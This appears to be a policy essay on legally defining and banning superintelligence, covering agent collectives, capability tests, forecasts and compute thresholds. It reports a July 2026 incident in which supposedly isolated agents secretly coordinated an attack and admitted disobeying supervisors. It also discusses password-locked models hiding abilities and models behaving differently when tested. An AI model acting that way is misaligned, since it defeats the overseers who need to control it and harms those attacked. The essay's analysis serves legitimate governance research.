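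*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a design for economies of AI agents. The design monitors individual agents and pairs of agents, so it would not detect a larger group that was turning into a single intelligence. A computer can easily check the 499,500 pairs among a thousand agents, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, too many to check. Instead of checking every group, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

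### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can form a group even when their developer intends to keep them apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Axios, the agents tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to each other that they were disobeying their supervisors.

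If the law had defined a system by its developer's design, these would have been 1,200 separate systems. A definition based on behaviour would have treated at least the 700 attackers as a group. The behavioural definition is better for a ban, because the danger came from what the agents did together. But it leaves open whether the other 500 belonged to the group, since they might have supplied useful information without taking part. It also means that a company could start operating a group without knowing it. (Breaking into one company is far short of disempowering humanity, so this group would not have been a superintelligence under that part of Sanders and Casar's definition.)

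The existing drafts barely mention groups. ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to report each year on the "aggregation or coalescence" of dangerous capabilities, but its criminal offences refer to "an ASI system". A prosecutor could still try to charge someone over a group, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 singular words in a statute normally include the plural. American federal law has a similar rule. The defence would reply that this rule does not make a group of individually legal systems illegal. Because a conviction could mean 20 years or life in prison, the law should specify whether it applies to agents working together.

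### When the parts have different owners

OpenAI ran all the agents in the July incident, so it was clear which company to hold responsible. Suppose instead that twelve companies each run a few dozen agents, which buy services from one another in an online market. Together the agents can do something that the law forbids, but no single company's agents could do it alone.

Under ControlAI's draft, only a "person" can commit an offence. The term includes companies, partnerships and unincorporated associations, but a group of twelve competitors that trade with each other is probably none of these. Each company operates its own agents, and arguably nobody operates the whole group of agents. Prosecutors could accuse each company of facilitating the development of a superintelligence, but a company that had no reason to know what the other eleven were running would have a good defence. Tomašev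 and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands", in which it is hard to hold anyone accountable because so many contributed.

The problem is worse when the work is spread across countries. ControlAI treats an activity as taking place in the United Kingdom if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. If the twelve companies were in twelve countries with the same rule, each country might conclude that too little of the work had happened on its territory.

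One solution is to hold whoever connects the agents responsible. This works when a company has written software to coordinate them, but Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could also emerge without a coordinator, as agents find and hire each other. The researchers propose running agent markets in controlled environments, separate from the open internet, where people check the agents' output before it affects the outside world. A ban could then put legal duties on the market's operator, who can see the traffic and disconnect the agents. The ban would have less effect on agents that found another way to communicate, as OpenAI's did.

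### Companies of people who use AI

A drug company with 5,000 scientists and good AI tools can already do research that no individual could. If a "system" included its staff, a broad definition of superintelligence might ban the company. The European definition of an AI system avoids this by requiring the system to be "machine-based". ControlAI's definition does not mention machines, software or computers. A court would probably rely on the word "artificial" to exclude a company's employees, but adding "machine-based" would remove the doubt.

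If the ban exempted every group that includes a person, a developer could escape it by hiring one. Tomašev and colleagues think a group's status depends on how much its people control. If the agents choose the goals and coordinate the work, and use people only for narrow tasks such as handling laboratory equipment, the group could still count as a patchwork AGI or superintelligence in a weaker sense.

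ControlAI's draft contains a similar test for precursor skills such as hacking. An AI has such a skill "independently" if human involvement is only nominal, if people only provide resources or carry out its instructions, or if they otherwise have no meaningful control over the important steps. A manager who approves 2,880 of an AI's plans in an eight-hour day spends ten seconds on each, and a court could reasonably call that involvement nominal. Scientists who choose what to study and which experiments to run have meaningful control. The draft does not apply this test to its definition of superintelligence, but a drafter could add it there. This would exempt the drug company but not a business whose managers approve whatever the AI proposes.

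## Whether a definition can be tested before the system exists

Once a legislature has settled what a ban covers, inspectors still have to decide whether a particular project breaks it, and they have no superintelligence to compare it with. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic effects of AI, thinks a ban therefore cannot work. The subtitle of his reply to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." His argument has four premises:

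1. No superintelligence exists.
2. Intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so nobody can measure it objectively.
3. No clear test separates a superintelligence from the AI already on sale.
4. Nobody can tell which AI research leads to superintelligence and which does not.

He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

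Superintelligence does not exist yet, but legislatures can ban things before they exist. Besides the protocol on blinding lasers, Parliament made it a crime in 2001 to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, although nobody had cloned a human being. Waiting for an example would also defeat the purpose of this ban. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that if someone developed superintelligence tomorrow, we would have no means of controlling it. (RUSI is a defence think tank.)

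The premise about research is weaker than it looks, because a law can name particular kinds of research instead of asking where each might lead. The premises about measurement and testing are more serious, but they combine three separate questions: whether a definition means anything, whether anyone can check that a test works without a superintelligence to try it on, and whether a forecast can show that a planned system would meet the definition.

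### Words without an example

Some phrases are clear even though nothing fits them. Patent examiners know what a perpetual motion machine would be, so they can reject applications for one. In 1990 no computer could beat the world chess champion, but people knew what would count as doing so.

"Intelligence" is less clear than "chess champion". Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that fears about AI rest on a word with no technical definition. He prefers to reason about computational hardness, or how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A computer that plans a delivery route by trying every order must try 3.6 million orders for 10 towns and about 2.4 quintillion for 20.

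Hardness has an exact definition, but it is a property of problems, so a court can't use it to decide whether an AI is better than people at solving them. A statute can list tasks, or describe damage as clause 3 of ControlAI's draft does, so it doesn't need to measure intelligence. Jerry Kaplan points out that an AI can pass a bar exam without being competent to practise law, which is a good reason to test it on legal work instead. Such a test would still have a clear meaning.

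One practical reason to write the test early is that people may change their criteria once a system meets them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named the events that should alarm them. These included AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. Both happened in 2026, and Aaronson complains that sceptics then asked for a new sign. A company on trial would have a much stronger motive to change the criteria.

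Developers themselves find it hard to fix the tests in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary safety rules, says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It recommends that developers instead make "a strong argument" for safety. This allows for new evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and a criminal law could not leave that standard to each developer.

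### Trying out a test with nothing to detect

Before selling a pregnancy test, a manufacturer tries it on women who are pregnant and on women who are not. These trials measure how often the test misses a pregnancy and how often it reports one that isn't there.

Before a superintelligence exists, a regulator can measure only how often a test for it raises false alarms. Suppose the regulator tests 100 existing models that everyone agrees are not superintelligent, and the test flags none of them. The false alarm rate is then probably below 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 100 independent tries would be less than 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). But the regulator still wouldn't know how often the test would miss a superintelligence, since a test that approved every system would get the same result.

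This asymmetry helps prosecutors more than inspectors. A jury mainly needs to know how often the test flags an innocent developer's system, while an inspector who approves a system needs to know how often the test misses a dangerous one. Even the false-alarm rate might be wrong for future systems, since a legal model released in 2028 could be much more capable than any of the 100.

Regulators have no superintelligence on which to test a definition, but they can partly make up for this by using systems that are superhuman at one thing. For example, they could ask ordinary club players to write a chess test, then check whether the best chess programs score higher on it than the world champion. If both get full marks, tests written this way will probably also fail to distinguish superhuman systems from the best humans at other skills.

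Researchers can also hide an ability in a model and see whether testers find it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Retraining on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough. But they warned that the technique may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which might be unavailable if a model's hidden abilities exceed any person's.

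### Examiners who know less than the system

Most tests need someone who knows the right answers. Like the ten-domain scale, such tests can show that an AI has reached human level, but not how far it has surpassed that level. If the questions called for judgement, the examiners might mark a better AI's answers wrong.

Machine-checked proofs would let a regulator set problems that nobody has solved and still mark the answers. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a simple program checks that each step follows from the ones before, which is much easier than finding the proof. Nobody would need to understand the proof, but someone would have to confirm that the formal statement matched the original problem.

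Understanding can take much longer than checking. OpenAI published 372 papers of AI-produced mathematics in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) looks forward to what mathematicians could do if and when they understood the ideas in all of them. An examiner who had to understand each paper before marking it would take far too long.

A few other skills are easy to check. An inspector can confirm that an AI has copied a secret file from a practice network, even if the inspector doesn't know how it got in. But there is no quick way to check a plan for winning a war or persuading a parliament. The only sure evidence is the outcome, which the ban is meant to prevent. An inspector can therefore measure superhuman ability in mathematics and some kinds of hacking, but not in everything that would matter in a struggle for control.

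### What a low score proves

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what an AI can do but not an upper bound, and they think current methods cannot overcome this limit. An AI that fails to break into a network during a test may be unable to do it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by a large amount after a change of software, which shows how misleading a low score can be. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in a test a less reliable guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

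Developers sometimes draw reassuring conclusions from weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. Part of the evidence was a survey on the use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and their lack of detail, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. The conclusion may still be true despite these weaknesses.

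A statute could specify how much testing is enough, so that everyone knows the standard in advance. It might require a team of twenty to search for the prohibited ability for three months, with full access to the weights and permission to retrain the model. If the team found nothing, the developer could legally continue. The model might still have the ability, so a cautious legislature would also require a safety margin below the prohibited level.

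### Forecasting a system from its plans

Before training starts, there are no weights to test, so a court or regulator has to rely on a forecast. No theory for predicting an AI's capabilities is comparable to the physics available before the first nuclear explosion, in 1945. Browne recalls that some physicists worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Because they understood much of the physics, they could calculate that this was extremely unlikely, and they went ahead.

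Developers do have one useful measurement, called "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer (not the Stanford critic), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after this stage. But pretraining loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to do things such as write code and solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

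Loss is also hard to predict far ahead. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have allowed about seven years for the progress that was then made in one.

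OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, another way of expressing loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing AI down. They note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

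Forecasts of AI progress as a whole have often been badly wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. The last row of the table comes from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks well-known predictions.

| Event | Forecast | Result |
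|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
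| AI smarter than any human (Elon Musk) | End of 2025 | Did not happen by then |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters but still underestimated its progress. He had predicted 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, so a ban timed to that forecast would have taken effect more than three years late. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon. In Todd's view, anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger gives a worse assessment, counting four of five settled predictions as wrong, but it selects the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample.

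Some forecasts were good. Todd expected AI to complete six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which seems on track, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. But these forecasts cover the whole industry, and a court would need one for a particular company's next model. The company's own staff could probably make the best forecast, because they have the data from its earlier training runs.

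### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

Anthropic already has a rule that a forecast can trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would meet it by building models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by coming to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI.

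Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and training methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be about 81-fold (9 × 9). The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

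On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing describes where the company's research is heading rather than any single model.

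According to the filing, waiting for observations is risky because much of the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic also disclosed that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

Outsiders can't fully check the decision. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and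 that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The material METR could not share included the forecasts for future models.

Experts disagreed even about whether the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Disagreement this close to the threshold is tolerable under a voluntary policy, but in a criminal trial it would probably be enough for an acquittal.

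The consequences are also much milder than those of a ban. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue goals it has set itself in a public safety plan, including ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic does not have to stop training. If its forecast is wrong, it will have spent money on precautions it didn't yet need.

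A ban could borrow the trigger but would have to change who operates it. If a company's own expectations create legal duties, it has a reason to make low forecasts or none at all. The law could require every large developer to submit a forecast to the regulator before training and compare it with the finished model. After several models, the regulator would know which developers usually guessed too low. The regulator could also keep the forecasts secret from competitors, which would address Anthropic's reason for its redactions.

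### Two kinds of mistake

Any rule that relies on uncertain tests and forecasts will sometimes ban a harmless system and sometimes permit a prohibited one. The burden of proof determines how often each happens. In a hypothetical example, developers propose 200 systems, of which 20 would turn out to be superintelligences and 180 would be harmless, but the regulator doesn't know which are which.

| A system is banned if... | Harmless systems banned | Superintelligences permitted |
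|---|---|---|
| the state proves beyond reasonable doubt that it would be a superintelligence | 0 | 15 |
| the state shows that this is more likely than not | 3 | 8 |
| the state has reasonable grounds for suspicion | 32 | 2 |
| the developer cannot prove that it would be harmless | 80 | 0 |

The evidence is the same in every row. Better tests could reduce both kinds of mistake, but changing the burden of proof only reduces one kind by increasing the other.

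The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If permitting a superintelligence is as bad as banning 10 harmless systems, the suspicion rule does the least harm. Its total harm is 52 (32 + 2 × 10), compared with 83 for the "more likely than not" rule and 80 for the rule that puts the burden on developers. If permitting a superintelligence is more than 24 times as bad as banning a harmless system, putting the burden on developers does the least harm. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction would put the figure far above 24, while Jerry Kaplan, who expects AI to help cure diseases and prevent car accidents, would put it much lower.

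A legislature can't choose the last row for a criminal trial, because defendants are entitled to the presumption of innocence. But it can use different burdens of proof for different decisions. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and selling it without approval is an offence even if the medicine works. An AI law could likewise make developers prove their case to get permission for a project. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt only that the accused went ahead without permission. ControlAI's draft partly follows this approach, since the Home Secretary needs only a reasonable belief to suspend work.

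This would make the ban enforceable, but it would also make Jerry Kaplan's conclusion partly right. If Barnett and Thiergart are correct that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on an AI's abilities, developers of the most capable models could not prove by testing that their models were harmless, and the law would stop much work that would never have led to superintelligence. It wouldn't have to stop all AI research, because developers of small, specialised programs could show how little computing power they used.

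## Limits on the computing power used in training

A drafter who can't test for superintelligence can instead limit something that inspectors can measure, usually the computing power used in training. It serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, which is not possible for the finished model's abilities. Only a few companies make the specialised chips that large runs need. Scher and colleagues propose tracing these chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

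### Counting the operations

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. In training, each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: a multiplication and an addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. This gives the standard estimate:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' estimate for R1, which had further training, is a little higher.

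The law has to specify which parameters to count when estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them to process each token. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the estimate from counting only those used for each token.

An inspector can check a developer's figure against its hardware. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. At 989 trillion operations a second, its chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so the estimate implies that they ran at about 35% of that speed, which is plausible. If the inspector found records of 20 million chip-hours, the company would have some explaining to do. (Chips work about twice as fast on shorter, less precise numbers, so the inspector also needs to know the number format.)

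### The MIRI limits

The MIRI draft agreement combines limits on training with a limit on unmonitored hardware.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Needs neither |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place | Allowed only at a monitored site |

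Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and they think setting them too high would do far more harm than setting them too low. In the middle band, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved training methods.

The hardware limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could quickly break the main prohibition with a cluster that small. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so a small laboratory could do a training run that needs approval without having enough chips to be subject to inspection.

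The agreement sets a lower limit for further training than for initial training because it lets people keep using existing models. A developer could start with a model that had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train and build on what it had already learned. Further training can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, and attributes the gains to reinforcement learning.

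A drafter also has to decide whether to add successive training runs together. Eleven runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each stay below the limit for further training, but together they total almost 10²⁴ FLOP.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a retrained version of an already covered model if the retraining exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at market prices. The cost condition would have protected small companies. But as chips improve, $10 million buys more computing, so a company could do more retraining each year without meeting that condition.

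### Thresholds that trigger duties

Most laws that refer to training compute don't ban anything. They use it to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents |
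| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | 10²⁶ | Developer must take part in federal testing |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | Model counts as a frontier system, with safety rules for its developer |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Training is prohibited |

The European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses the risks that justify the extra duties. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can impose the duties on a model below the threshold.

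SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. The bill's scope was partly a political compromise, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators left out models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

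Anthropic's head of federal affairs confirmed that the company had shared its draft bill with a few congressional offices, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft's threshold as too low and warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. Sacks is right that a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper and each year more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP.

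A rough threshold is easier to defend when it only imposes duties on developers than when it prohibits development. A developer whose harmless model falls under California's law has to write some unnecessary reports, but if the MIRI limit covers such a model, nobody may build it without a special exemption.

### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

A fixed limit also permits more capable models as training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run of C FLOP after t years achieves what would have taken C × gᵗ FLOP at the start.

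Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a newer estimate of about sixfold. The table applies both rates to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the last column shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep the permitted capability constant.

| Years | Equivalent at the start, threefold rate | Equivalent at the start, sixfold rate | Limit needed, sixfold rate |
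|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

At the sixfold yearly rate, the computing power needed to match a given model falls a hundredfold in about 2.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 6), for example from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The two MIRI limits are a hundredfold apart, so by then a run small enough to need no approval could produce a model that would have required the largest permitted run at the start.

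The hardware limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient. At 40% of maximum speed, about 290 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after two years eight H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time, fewer than the 16 that anyone may keep without monitoring. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. Their draft therefore restricts research that would make training more efficient.

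These calculations may exaggerate how fast a limit would weaken under a ban. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers could not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, they would benefit less from such designs.

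But progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. At their usual rate of threefold a year, that is almost two years of progress. A regulator who lowered the limit once a year could therefore still act too late.

### The debate of 2024 and the figures of 2026

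In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued for compute thresholds because compute is easy to quantify, developers know the amount before training, and outsiders can verify it. But they recommended the thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, in part because small models can outperform much larger ones. She expected fixed thresholds to miss dangerous models.

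On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to a LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that cites a clarification from Anthropic.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a ban at that level would have permitted them. Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the threshold, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, and Anthropic would have duties under SB 53 if it had trained a single model above it.

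Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series and has now lowered that figure. Days before Kaplan's disclosure, Sacks associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). That could be right for the largest models, but it is more than ten times the figure for most of Anthropic's models. A regulator can't rely on outsiders' estimates and would need the developer's own records.

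The disclosure looked to backslashN like very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since dangerous training might soon fit on computers that nobody monitors. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that matching the original Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the latest methods.

That is a guess, but 10²⁶ operations is 100 times the main MIRI limit. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need 100 days to do that much computation, and a site that size is hard to hide. Kaplan's figures therefore don't show that anyone could train a leading model within the MIRI limits today, but they suggest that a ban would have to start with a low limit and keep lowering it.

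Hooker's criticism of fixed compute thresholds was right, at least for the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, that compute can serve as an initial filter, has held up better, because compute is still easier to verify than ability and Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. However, the filter still has to include the models that matter, and California's now misses many of them.

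In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

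### Computing after training

A limit on the computing power used in training does not restrict how much a model uses once it is trained. Reasoning models use more at that stage because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

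Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the number needed in training. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 74 billion operations per token. A thousand copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, less than a quarter of the maximum speed of 16 H100s. In practice, moving data in and out of memory slows the chips down, so an unmonitored cluster might run only hundreds of copies, which is still a large group of agents.

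Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they want to stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model. They think that if someone has already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive monitoring. Their agreement would have been easier to apply in 2025 than now, since Anthropic has announced that it has met its own threshold for automated AI research.

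Training can also be hard to separate from use. A company could spend 10²⁵ FLOP running an existing model to write and check practice problems, then train a new model on them with less than 10²⁴. If the law counted only the second step, the project would be legal. The preamble to the EU AI Act closes this loophole by counting the computing used to generate training data. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt a task many times before the developer can adjust its weights.

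Another approach, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), is for AI companies to log every workload in chip-hours and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when the company slows down. Dean and Larsen concede that companies could cheat under the basic version, but think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to deceive the auditors.

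A 6% error may be acceptable for slowing a company down, but it is too large to enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. If a company had a million H100s and could hide the work of 60,000 of them, those chips could complete a prohibited run in about 12 hours.

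## Small improvements and margins below the threshold

Whatever a ban measures, developers will approach its limit in small steps. For example, customers might use a lawful model for a year without serious harm. If its successor scores one point higher on a capability index, the company's lawyers can argue that a model so similar to a legal one must also be legal. They can repeat the argument for each later model. Each model is similar to the one before it, but after twenty such releases the newest scores twenty points higher than the first.

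Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so someone who removes the grains one at a time should still have a heap when only one is left. The version for AI has two premises:

1. A model that scores 150 is not a superintelligence.
2. If a model is not a superintelligence, neither is a model that scores 0.1 points higher.

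If we apply the second premise 1,000 times, we must conclude that a model scoring 250 is not a superintelligence. By applying it more times, we could conclude the same about any score.

Philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong. A legislature can avoid the dispute by choosing a line, as it does when it makes people adults on their eighteenth birthday. But the choice is riskier for AI than for heaps, because there may be a real threshold at which an AI becomes able to defeat the people trying to control it. Nobody knows where that threshold is, so a legislature could draw its line on the wrong side of it.

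Measurement error would help a company defend a series of small improvements in court. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a prosecutor had to prove that each model was more capable than the last, a one-point difference would be too small to prove.

### Three ways to limit the steps

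A law can fix a line, cap each increase, or cap the rate of increase. To compare them, assume that the best lawful model scores 160 and that the legislature wants to keep AI below 180. (Both numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows what a superintelligence would score.)

With a fixed line at 180, a regulator compares every model with the line instead of with its predecessor, so the number of steps the developer took doesn't matter. The line will look arbitrary to a developer whose model scores 180.1, but a speed limit also looks arbitrary to a driver caught just above it. A more serious problem is that the legislature must choose the number before anyone knows where the danger starts.

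A cap of two points per model would not keep AI below 180. A company that released a model every month would improve by 24 points a year and reach 180 in ten months. Epoch AI has recorded a slower rate, 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The cap would need a minimum interval between models, which would make it a cap on the rate of improvement. Small steps do make testing easier, because testers can examine each change before the developer builds on it.

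With a cap of five points a year, the model would reach 180 in four years instead of about 17 months. Safety researchers would have more time, but the model would still cross the threshold.

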